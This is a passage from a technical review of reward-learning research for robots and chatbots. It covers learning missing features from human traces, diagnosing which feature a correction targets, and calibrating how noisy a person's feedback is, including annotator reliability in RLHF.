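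Participants watched an instruction video, read a manual and practised with a feature for distance from a person. After ten practice traces, they saw what the robot had learned and how they could have taught it better. They then taught the table, laptop and proxemics features with ten traces each, and saw the results only at the end.

The features participants taught were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964), but Bobu and colleagues don't claim that the two are equally good, and a study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate difference.

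In the questionnaire, participants tended to agree that the robot had learned what they wanted. The evidence that they found the teaching easy was weaker. Several knew which traces they wanted to give but struggled to draw them with a mouse, which might have been easier with a real arm. Before seeing the results, people who taught all three features better than average were also more confident that they had succeeded (p = 0.001). So a person's own impression of how the teaching went may be useful to the robot.

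The researchers then used these features to learn rewards for the tasks with one missing feature. They took the weights from an expert's corrections because pushing the arm properly in the simulator was too hard. Even so, the rewards were better than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001).

The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. An owner who has just pushed the arm has to work out what bothered her, and Bobu and colleagues say they have yet to test whether people can do that. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know where to start a trace. Others, such as a line the cup must never cross, are awkward to teach because they change abruptly.

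The robot could take over some of the planning by choosing where each trace should start. Bobu and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same traces and asking for the next trace in a place where the networks disagree, but they have not tried it.

### Teaching every feature in advance

The journal version also covers a robot that starts with no features. A designer, or an owner setting up the robot for her home, teaches it each feature separately with traces, then gives a few demonstrations from which the robot learns only the weights. The robot doesn't have to detect that a feature is missing before learning it, so it needs no estimate of β.

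The researchers tested this with rewards that depended on one, two or three features. The robot got ten traces per feature and one demonstration per feature in the reward, while the comparison method got ten demonstrations per feature. With three features, that came to about 1,120 recorded states for the robot and 1,920 for the comparison method.

| True reward depends on | Error of the learned reward | Planned paths |
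|---|---|---|
| Table | The comparison method caught up with enough demonstrations | About equally good |
| Table and laptop | Lower with traces | Better with traces |
| Table, laptop and proxemics | Lower with traces | Better with traces |

Across all three tasks, the advantage in planned paths was not statistically significant. For the two harder tasks alone, the researchers report p = 0.0097, but the printed statistic, F(1,397) = 5.75, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017.

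Combining several features that the twelve participants taught in the simulator gave no significant improvement over deep inverse reinforcement learning. A single one had been enough for an improvement when the other features were exact. Errors in several features probably add up, and the robot has no exact feature to rely on. Bobu and colleagues advise caution about this result too, because the comparison method again had an expert's data from the real arm.

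Teaching features in advance also depends on somebody thinking of all of them. If the owner realises that she minds hot coffee near her lap only when the arm swings past, the robot still has to notice from her push that a feature is missing.

### When nothing was missing

The experiments did not test whether the robot can detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues assume the robot can tell whether its features explain an input, and rely on earlier work for this. In every experiment with a missing feature, they had removed the feature themselves. The robot's program compares β̂ with a threshold, which they set at 0.1 without much tuning, but they do not report how many correct requests, misses or false alarms it produced.

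A fixed threshold also has the same weakness as β̂ for hard pushes. The example push (3, 4) would narrowly pass the threshold and let the robot carry on, but the same push made twice as hard would stop the arm.

A false alarm disrupts the owner more when the robot responds by learning a new feature than when it uses the damped update. With the damped update, the robot mostly ignores one clumsy push, and she pushes again. To learn a feature, the arm stops in the middle of its task, perhaps holding a full cup, and asks her for about ten guided movements from different places and in different directions.

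The person may not know which feature to teach the robot. Bobu and colleagues consider it fair to assume that people know which aspect they were correcting, since they have just intervened. But if her hand slipped while she was lowering the cup, that aspect is the distance to the table, which the robot already has as a feature. She might teach it again, and the robot would then have two versions of one feature and adjust the weight of whichever changed more.

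The robot would also learn from the slip. After the lesson, it applies the full update to the original push without checking whether the new feature explains that push. The weights therefore change even if the damped update would have ignored the push as unreliable.

Even a fairly good test could produce mostly false alarms, because most pushes are probably about features already in the robot's model. Suppose that 5 pushes in 100 are about a missing feature, and that the robot detects 4 of them but also stops for 15 of the other 95. Then 15 of its 19 requests are unnecessary, and at ten traces each, the owner has to make 150 extra movements.

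To deal with a badly taught feature, Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot could estimate β again with the new feature included, or show the person what it has learned and let her reject it. Either check would catch some useless features, but only after she had given all the traces.

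## Deciding which feature is wrong and asking the person about it

In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot asks its owner for feature traces after every push it can't explain, even if it already has the feature she was correcting. Later systems try to work out what is wrong before they ask, and some ask for less input.

### A feature that stayed behind when the laptop moved

If the laptop was in the same place in every trace, the robot can't tell whether the person meant the laptop or that part of the table. Bobu and colleagues avoided this by recording traces with the laptop in several places, which is more work for the teacher. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) instead has the robot work out which one the person meant from a push.

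Suppose the laptop is now half a metre further along the table. The robot carries coffee over it, and the owner pushes the arm away. The robot first estimates β̂ as usual, and if β̂ is high it updates its weights. If β̂ is low, the robot tests each feature again as if the laptop had never moved. It shifts the planned path and the corrected path back by half a metre, so that they pass the laptop's old position just as the real paths pass the new one. For each feature, it then looks for the smallest push u*_Δ that would have had the same effect there:

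β̂_Δ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*_Δ‖²))

A high β̂_Δ means that the feature explains the push once it is shifted to the laptop's new position. The robot makes that shift, estimates β̂ again and updates the weights from the same push, so the owner doesn't have to teach it anything. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the owner for traces.

Lourenço and colleagues tried this on a simulated seven-jointed arm with a laptop, a vase and a learned feature for each. At the laptop's new position, the planned and corrected paths both scored 0 on both features, so neither feature could explain the push. With the laptop's change of position undone, its feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, and the person's push was the smallest that would have that effect. The vase feature stayed at 0, so the robot moved only the laptop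 feature. This single example had no participants and only two features, which lie far apart, so it shows how the method works but not how often it is right.

### Why not add a feature every time?

If the robot had asked for traces, it would have learned a second laptop feature for the new position. The first feature would keep its weight, so the arm would still avoid an empty patch of table. Lourenço and colleagues warn that a feature list that grows this way leads to spurious correlations and wrong learning later.

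Suppose the robot has two features that agree in every demonstration, because the laptop was always in one of the places where both are correct. Only the sum of their weights then affects the fit, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the demonstrations exactly as well as weights of 2 and −1. If the laptop moves to a place where only the second feature is high, the first pair gives a cost of 0.5 there, and the second gives a cost of −1, which draws the cup towards the laptop. A longer list of features also makes the next missing feature harder to notice, as it did with the kitchen demonstrations.

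### What the diagnosis does with a careless push

The question still depends on two confidence estimates. Lourenço and colleagues assume that a low β̂ must come from the features, since no weights can explain the push. If the owner's hand slips and no object has moved, the robot asks her to teach a feature that isn't missing. If objects have moved, the slip may match one of the features by chance. With five features and three moved objects, the robot makes fifteen comparisons, and if each had an independent 5% chance of an accidental match, at least one would match 54% of the time. The robot would then attach a feature to the wrong object without asking her.

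A gentle push causes the opposite error. When the push changes no known feature, the smallest push with the same effect on the known features is no push, so β̂ depends only on how hard the person pushed. With seven joints, λ = 1 and the threshold of 0.1 that Bobu and colleagues used, the robot would treat any push whose squared torques add up to less than 35 as explained. It would learn nothing from the push and keep moving over the laptop.

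Lourenço and colleagues leave for future work how to tell a wrong feature list from a wrong Boltzmann model of the person. They would also like the robot to ask the person when it is unclear which feature needs correcting.

### Features that the person neglected

A robot can have the right feature and still not know how much it matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person teaching a robot to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. She also cares about the distance from the laptop, but it varies across her demonstrations. This feature is *underspecified*, meaning that the demonstrations provide little information about its weight.

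The method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying or ASQ, gives each feature its own β:

P(demonstration) is proportional to exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

Here Φ₁ is the total of feature 1 along the path, and β₁ measures how consistently the person attended to it. As with a single β, the demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ for each feature. Somebody who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 1) but hardly attends to it (β = 0.1) gives the same demonstrations as somebody who hardly cares (θ = 0.1) but attends fully (β = 1), so the robot has to ask the person which is true.

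ASQ decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If three paths pass the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres, the variance is 1, and the person was probably watching the distance. If they pass at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres, the variance is 400, and the person is more likely to have neglected the distance. What counts as a large variance differs between features, so the designer first simulates demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others. This gives a reference curve for each feature when it is attended to and another when it is ignored, much like the curves Bobu and colleagues fitted to recorded pushes. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best fits the variances.

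Irrelevant features also vary widely, so a language model, GPT-5.2, judges beforehand whether a typical person would expect problems if the robot ignored a given feature. In one simulated scene, this is meant to keep the robot from asking about an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

The robot then inserts the name of the neglected feature into a fixed sentence, for example to say that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it learns from both sets of demonstrations, it assumes a low β for the neglected features and a high β for the rest in the original set, and the opposite in the new set. The designer tunes the two values in simulation. β is therefore an assumption about which features the person was paying attention to, and the robot never estimates it from how well its model fits.

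### An explanation against a preview

The researchers tested three ways of asking for demonstrations with twelve people and a real robot arm. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the preview condition, it first carried out the path it currently rated best. In the explanation condition, it named the neglected feature. In each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot was unsure about distance to a person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other.

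| Measure | Unguided | Preview | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the learned reward, where 1 is the full range from worst to best | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The difference in reward was significant (p < 0.001) but small, and the robot used the special β values only in the explanation condition. The researchers justify this by noting that the robot knew what the person was attending to only in that condition. When they used the same β values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the special values, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. So most of the gain came from the robot knowing what each demonstration was about, which it learned from the explanation.

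The explanation changed what people did. They mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after a preview they often picked the wrong one. But the wording was ambiguous. Some people took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to stay as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and came closer than they otherwise would have. In the laptop task, the standard deviation of the distance feature across participants rose from 0.062 in the unguided condition to 0.137.

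Workload and preference did not differ significantly. One participant who preferred the preview liked making a small change to an existing path. The study did not test the robot's diagnosis, because the explanation always named the right feature. It also did not test whether the explanation helps an owner who hasn't worked out what she wants, because participants heard all four goals before each condition.

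### Carelessness as a reason to ask

In ASQ, high variance in a relevant feature triggers the question, so the robot is looking for carelessness about one feature. Asking about that feature is more useful than discounting the whole demonstration. Someone who is careless about everything would get a request that names every relevant feature, which helps her less.

The method treats a person who doesn't care about a feature much like one who cares but demonstrates carelessly. If the language model predicts that a typical owner would care about the laptop, the robot asks for demonstrations even from an owner who doesn't. She may politely give demonstrations that avoid the laptop, and the robot, assuming a high β, would then learn a preference she doesn't have. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests first asking whether the feature matters.

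ASQ also assumes that its list of features is complete. If the owner is keeping hot coffee away from her body and the robot has no feature for that, her distance from the laptop may vary a lot, and the robot would ask her about the laptop. A variance test therefore cannot replace the alarm for a missing feature, and would have to run only after that alarm had been checked and had not gone off.

### Choosing between two paths

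Merker and colleagues keep ASQ's diagnosis but replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons, arguing that the person has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. The robot shows her two motions and she picks the better one. Before the first comparison, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then chooses the pair of motions it expects to learn the most from, which will usually differ in a neglected feature. It can also tell her which feature to look at.

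In simulation, resetting the robot's belief in this way improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that selects questions from the uncorrected belief. In a study with twelve people, both the corrected belief and the explanation significantly improved the reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The explanation also reduced workload. Physical demand was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm in the earlier study, although the difference in overall workload between these two groups was not significant.

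These gains depend on a correct diagnosis, which the researchers gave the robot in the user study. In simulation, when the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse reward. Explanations also stopped helping after a while in simulation when only one feature was neglected. A person who looks only at the laptop gives answers that don't show how to balance the laptop against everything else.

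The robot still does not estimate β from behaviour. It assumes the same positive β for every feature when it gives no explanation, and a β of 0 for every feature the explanation doesn't name when it gives one. A person who answers carelessly would therefore mislead the robot, and its belief would not show that her answers fit badly.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* relies on the person to identify which feature is wrong. The robot replays one fixed motion while she moves objects until she finds the motion acceptable, and the object she moved indicates that feature.

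The system, called FERRET, treats the movement of an object as a feature trace. The model that worked best with such traces takes as input the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. In these coordinates, moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left changes the input in the same way as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right, so the robot can learn from either. People give the traces in extended reality, where a virtual arm can start right over a laptop without damaging anything.

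The researchers compared this model with Bobu and colleagues' network and with two versions of a model that works out the relations between objects for itself:

| What the robot should learn | Result |
|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop, taught by moving the arm | All the models learned it |
| Avoid the laptop, taught by moving the laptop | Only the model with relative positions learned it consistently |
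| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Only the model with relative positions came close, and only after somebody moved the laptop |
| Avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup | Bobu and colleagues' network learned the same feature for open and closed cups, and the two versions of the other model had almost no error for the closed cup |

The last result came from ordinary arm traces, not from moving objects. The robot got traces with an open cup and an equal number with a closed cup, which were marked as showing no preference. The result also depended on a designer having listed "open" as an attribute. If the owner cared whether the cup was hers, the robot would have no attribute to represent that.

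FERRET has no trigger and no confidence estimate, so the person has to decide when to teach. The robot assumes that she moved the object because of the robot's motion. If she moves the laptop to answer an email, or knocks the cup aside while reaching for it, the robot still learns from the edit. Moving two objects at once brings back some of the old ambiguity. These errors should be rare in a deliberate teaching session, but a robot that watched for edits all day would need a way to discount the misleading ones. The researchers made all the traces themselves and leave a user study for later, so there is no evidence yet about how carefully ordinary people would make them.

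FERRET and the method of Lourenço and colleagues could complement each other. When the robot can't tell whether the laptop or the vase prompted a push, it could ask the owner to move whichever one is in the way.

### Letting a language model name the feature

All these methods need somebody to supply the feature, either in a list or by teaching it. A language model can instead propose one from a description of the scene. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a system that does this without asking the person anything. The robot learns weights for its current features from her demonstrations and computes the best path under those weights. GPT-4o receives that path, her path and a description of the task, names one feature that explains the difference, and writes code to measure it. The robot then learns new weights,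 and the cycle repeats until its path is close enough to hers.

In a simulated arm task with one missing feature, ALGAE's learned reward scored between 0.66 and 0.90 when the goal position changed, where 1 is the best possible path. A language model that listed all the features in advance, without seeing how the robot's path differed, scored between 0.51 and 0.58, partly because it listed many irrelevant ones. For distance to a person, a model that proposed both features and weights did as well as ALGAE. ALGAE also worked on a real four-legged robot with an arm, with three demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to learn to keep a wet rag away from a textbook.

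Any sufficiently large difference between the person's path and the robot's triggers ALGAE. Peng and colleagues measured that difference using the true list of features, which a robot in a home would not have. Such a robot would need another way to decide whether its features were good enough, and a confidence estimate such as β̂ is an obvious candidate. ALGAE has no such estimate, so a clumsy demonstration could mislead it. The instructions to the language model state that the person's path is correct and the robot's is wrong, and ask for a feature that accounts for this. If the person's hand wobbled past an apple, the model could well propose the distance to the apple.

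### Corrections in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which waits for the person to say what is wrong. GPT-4o then changes the feature list in up to three ways. It adds a feature if the existing ones don't cover her correction, widens a feature that is too specific, and removes features that don't matter. If she tells the robot not to spill coffee on the laptop, it can add a laptop feature, widen it to all electronics and drop its feature for a bowl. Widening goes further than the repair by Lourenço and colleagues, which moves a feature to the same laptop in another place or copies it to a similar object.

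The researchers tested FLEX in small grid worlds with seven kinds of error in the feature list. In one, a robot that knows only its goal and an irrelevant fridge hears that it shouldn't burn itself on the stove. It should add the stove, widen it to include the kettle, and drop the fridge. The scores again run from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best:

| Change the list needs | ALGAE, which only adds | One open-ended request to the language model | FLEX |
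|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Widen | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and widen | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and widen | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so a method with only one of them was bound to do poorly. But the table supports the warning about adding features every time. In a simulated arm task with five consecutive corrections, the other methods also got worse as irrelevant features accumulated, while FLEX's performance stayed high.

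In separate tests of 105 trials each, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, widening 5.7% and removing 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would produce at least one wrong edit. Twelve people typed their own corrections and watched the robot in simulation, but the researchers had fixed in advance what it should learn. The participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences.

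FLEX tests for a missing feature only by asking the language model whether the current list covers the correction. The model's yes-or-no answer relies on common sense about what people usually want, and the researchers concede that the test fails for personal or unusual preferences. The test also doesn't estimate how reliable the person is. In one of their test sequences, the person sees only a bowl on the table, wrongly thinks it matters, and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for closeness to the bowl. FLEX can remove the feature when a later correction shows that the bowl is irrelevant, but until then the robot has no way to detect the mistake.

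## Measuring how noisy a person is against a known goal

A language model that treats every correction as accurate cannot allow for a careless person. A confidence estimate, β, can, but a low β may also mean that the robot's model is missing a feature. One way to measure carelessness separately is to give the person a goal that the robot can represent, so that a low β cannot come from the robot not knowing what she wants. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tried this with simulated and real people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

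### Fitting β when the reward is known

In the calibration phase, the person receives a reward function r′ and gives feedback as if it were her own. The robot then looks for the β that makes her choices most probable:

β̂ = the β that maximises the sum, over all her choices, of β × r′(choice) − log(sum of exp(β × r′(option)) over all the options)

This is the logarithm of the Boltzmann choice model with θ filled in, so β is the only unknown. Suppose she answers 20 comparisons in which one option is always better by one unit. If she picks the better one 19 times, β̂ is ln(19/1), or 2.9. If she picks it 12 times, β̂ is ln(12/8), or 0.4. If she picks it all 20 times, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the designer has to set a maximum for β.

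The robot fits β separately for each kind of feedback, because steering a robot may be much harder than saying which of two paths is better. The formula stays the same, but the options differ:

| Feedback | What the person chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A move at every step | The moves available from that position |
| Comparison | The better of two trajectories | The two trajectories |
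| Emergency stop | When to stop the robot on its planned path | Every moment from the start of the path to its end |

Suppose the three steps of a planned path have rewards of 1, 1 and −3. Stopping after zero, one, two or three steps gives totals of 0, 1, 2 and −1. A person with β = 1 stops at the best moment, after two steps, 64% of the time, and a person with β = 5 does so 99% of the time. Someone who stops the robot too early or too late therefore gets a lower β for stops, regardless of her β for comparisons.

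Ghosal and colleagues' model of demonstrations differs from the kitchen robot's, which treats whole trajectories as the options. In their test world, moves sometimes go astray at random, so nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance. Their model scores each move, as the drone's does, but it assumes the person will be just as noisy afterwards, whereas the drone's assumes she will act perfectly.

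### Too much trust and too little

The simulations use a grid of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours. A reward function gives each colour a value, and the robot considers 1,000 such functions, all with weight vectors of length 1. It calibrates β on four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each, then gets five pieces of feedback about an unknown one. The calibration was accurate when the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, with an average error in β of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops.

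Ghosal and colleagues measure success by *normalised regret*, which is 0 if the robot acts as well as it would if it knew the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. When the simulated people were very noisy, a robot that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than one that used the fitted β. The robot with the fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true β.

Overestimating β does damage because the robot treats the person's mistakes as strong evidence about her reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person's choice is worse than the best option, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, each making a different option better by one unit, and the person's real β is 1. In five comparisons, she will pick the worse option at least three times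 in about one case in eight. If she picks it exactly three times, a robot that assumes β = 1 still gives the true hypothesis a probability of 27%, while one that assumes β = 10 gives it 0.005%.

Now suppose she is almost perfect and gets all five right. A robot that wrongly assumes β = 1 still assigns 99% probability to the true hypothesis. If it assumes β = 0.1, it assigns only 62%, so a robot that assumes too low a value has to ask more questions.

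However, their proof that underestimating β is safe does not hold in general. They claim that if the person never errs, the true reward is a most likely explanation of her choices for any assumed β. Suppose the true reward is 0.8 for a red tile and 0.6 for a blue one, and she correctly chooses red. If the robot assumes β = 1, the true reward gives her choice a probability of 55%, but a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives it 73%. The robot exaggerates the difference between the tiles to explain why someone it assumes is noisy chose correctly.

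The simulations are better evidence. Underestimating β hardly raised regret, although it made the inferred weights less accurate. When the simulated people were short-sighted, the robot did nearly as well assuming β = 0.5 as it did with a fitted β, and it did worse assuming β = 5.

### People with systematic biases

Real mistakes often follow a pattern, which the Boltzmann model cannot represent. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such patterns. Myopic people undervalue later rewards, people with an extremal bias dwell on the most intense moments, and optimists overestimate the chance of a good outcome. In one test, the simulated demonstrators were both myopic and extremal:

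| What the robot assumed | Normalised regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| β fitted in calibration | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| The exact biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Fitting a single number, β, thus recovered most of what the robot lost by not knowing the biases. It makes the robot more cautious about everything the person does, but does not identify what kind of mistake she makes. Fitting β did not help with optimists, and the improvement for emergency stops by myopic people was slight and not significant.

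The optimists' β̂ also varied more with the reward function they were pursuing, while myopic people's β̂ stayed nearly the same. A value the robot measures on one goal may therefore be wrong for the next. With extreme optimism, no reward function explained the behaviour well.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the right reward function either. Extremely myopic people had a stable β̂ and behaved much as the Boltzmann model predicts, but the robot still did worse than one that knew their bias. Nearly all the reward functions explained their behaviour equally well, so the robot couldn't tell which one was true.

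### Which kind of feedback to ask for

A robot that can choose its questions also needs β to judge which answers will be informative. Demonstrations let the person pick from everything she could do, but in the simulations they were the most informative only when β was high. At low β, the robot learned more from comparisons, even though the person was equally rational in both.

A very noisy demonstrator chooses almost at random, and in a large set of options most choices reveal little about the reward. With a comparison, the robot can pick two options that differ in exactly what it needs to learn, but it may ask about a difference the person doesn't care about. In a small worked example with many unrevealing options, Ghosal and colleagues find that comparisons work better below about β = 1 and demonstrations work better above it.

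Here, underestimating β is no longer harmless. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Most of the harm came from the robot asking the wrong kind of question. In another simulation, the true values were between 0.1 and 1, but the robot assumed 10 for everything, and most of the harm came from overinterpreting the answers.

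### Seven people on a sliding grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people aged 21 to 58 in the same grid, with the value of each colour shown on the screen throughout. Participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They demonstrated with arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit.

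The researchers fitted β on four of a person's reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, then repeated this for each of the five. That gave 35 trials:

| Feedback the robot learned from | Fitted β compared with β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better (p = 0.02) |
| Comparisons | No significant difference (p = 0.34) |
| Whichever kind the robot chose to ask for | Better (p = 0.0001) |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so β = 1 was an underestimate and did little harm. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because each person contributed five trials and the test treated them as independent. The study also had no emergency stops.

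### A baseline for later readings

Ghosal and colleagues use the fitted β only to learn rewards better. It could also help a robot decide whether a low confidence estimate is unusual for a particular person, but they do not propose or test this use.

Suppose two owners calibrate on comparisons with a gap of one unit. An attentive owner picks the better option 95% of the time (β = 2.9), and a distracted one 60% of the time (β = 0.4). Each then answers ten questions about her own wishes, and the robot's best hypothesis accounts for only six of the answers. The estimate β̂ is 0.4 for both owners, so a fixed threshold would treat them alike. But if that hypothesis were true, the attentive owner would match it six times or fewer in only one in a thousand such tests, while the distracted owner would do so in 62% of them. The robot therefore has reason to doubt its features with the attentive owner,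 but little reason to do so with the distracted one.

The comparison is slightly biased because the robot picks its best hypothesis after seeing the answers. This makes people look more rational than they do when the goal is known, so the robot could miss a real problem with its model. The robot could correct for this by analysing the calibration answers a second time as if it didn't know the goal.

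The baseline itself is also uncertain. An owner who gets 19 of 20 calibration questions right could have a true success rate as low as 75%, and at that rate she would match six or fewer of ten answers 22% of the time. Work on chatbots offers a remedy for such small samples. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studies people who score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100 and use the scale differently. The method fits a line for each person and then pulls it towards the average person's:

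estimate = ω × the person's own fit + (1 − ω) × the average fit

ω = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's fit, so the estimate for someone with few ratings stays close to the average. For 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting a new score was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with this mixture. A robot could estimate an owner's β the same way, starting from a typical owner's value and adjusting it as evidence accumulates.

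More calibration doesn't help the distracted owner much. Her β is already so low that a feature missing from the robot's model can hardly reduce it further, so the robot would usually attribute its effect to her noisiness.

### Does the noise carry over?

The baseline only works if a person is about as noisy in the real task as in calibration. The seven-person study gives some support for this, since β̂ estimated from four reward functions improved inference on a fifth. But participants did not pursue goals of their own, and the fifth reward function was also on the screen, in the same session and with the same keys.

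Ghosal and colleagues say their calibration assumes that one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. They note that this has worked in a driving simulator and may be difficult elsewhere. An owner deciding how close coffee may come to her laptop has to work out what she wants, unlike a person reading values off a screen. Her hesitation would look like noise that calibration had not measured, so the robot would suspect a missing feature too often. Conversely, an owner bored by an artificial exercise might take less care during calibration than with her own cup, and the robot would suspect a missing feature too rarely.

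Stronger evidence comes from people who judge chatbot answers, because some of them judged the same thing twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical items. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores differed by that much on 240 of 673 pairs of similar requests. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

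The contradictions depended on the content, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. This is a problem for calibration with known answers, because it measures people on clear-cut items.

A person's reliability can also change over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in people's judgements as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A robot could likewise repeat a short calibration from time to time, using goals that resemble the real task.

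### Annotators who disagree with the model

Developers train a *reward model* on comparisons by many paid annotators, then train the chatbot to score well on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that a common way to represent differences in annotators' reliability is to give each one her own β in the Boltzmann choice model. They consider one value per person restrictive, since someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others, and describe newer models in which β varies with the context. Some of this work also uses β to decide which annotators to ask.

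Few annotators work towards a known goal, so the developer usually has to estimate reliability and reward together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this for PRISM's 1,500 annotators and finds that those fluent in English tend to give slightly more reliable judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics explain little or none of the variation in how often people contradict themselves. The two results are compatible because the first is about agreement with a reward model and the second is about agreement with oneself.

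Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, replace the known goal with an assumed true preference for each comparison. Their method first guesses these preferences, then estimates how often each annotator gives each label when a given preference is true. It uses those rates to improve the guesses and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then drops comparisons that look like ties and gives disputed ones less weight in training.

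The method can overrule a majority. Suppose there are no ties, three annotators who are right 60% of the time prefer one answer, and two who are right 90% of the time prefer the other. The odds are (0.9/0.1)² to (0.6/0.4)³, or 24 to 1, in favour of the two. But the training weight depends on how evenly the annotators' total reliability is split between the two answers. Here it is 1.8 for each, so the comparison gets the lowest possible weight, even though its label is 96% certain. That minimum is 0.5 and the upper limit is 1, so even an evenly split comparison has at least half the influence of a unanimous one.

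Horter and colleagues lower β wherever a language model flags a possible cognitive bias. They tested this method on training data in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. The resulting chatbot chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with the same β for every comparison. The biased labels were simulated, and the gain depended on how well the language model detected each bias. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, performance improved by at most one percentage point.

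The approaches respond to low reliability in different ways:

| Work | Evidence of unreliability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Disagreement with the inferred true preference | Corrects or drops the label, or reduces its weight |
| Horter and colleagues | A language model suspects bias | Reduces the weight |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Contradictory scores for the same or equivalent items | Depending on the cause, excludes the rating, reduces its weight or changes the question |

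None of these methods uses a low reliability estimate as a sign that the reward model is missing something. Huang and colleagues' method can even hide the problem. Suppose 30% of annotators consistently prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. If the inferred true preferences follow the majority, each annotator in the minority appears to be wrong nearly every time. The method may then count their votes for short answers as evidence for long ones, so disagreement that could have revealed a second kind of preference would instead increase the model's confidence in the majority's preference.

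Some researchers do blame the model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) questions whether a single reward model can capture such varied preferences. It reports that models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text formatting, and that stating in advance what each preference was about helped to avoid this. *Personalised* reward models, which Liu, Shi and Sun also describe, give different people or groups their own rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot reveal the mixture of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

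Repeating questions can reveal noise without a known goal. An annotator who always prefers short answers will make the same choice when she sees a pair again, while a careless one often won't. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this doesn't detect people who consistently interpret a word like "helpful" in their own way. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the reward model. In PluriHarms, removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts, and the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average.

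## Can a low rationality estimate tell noise from a missing feature?

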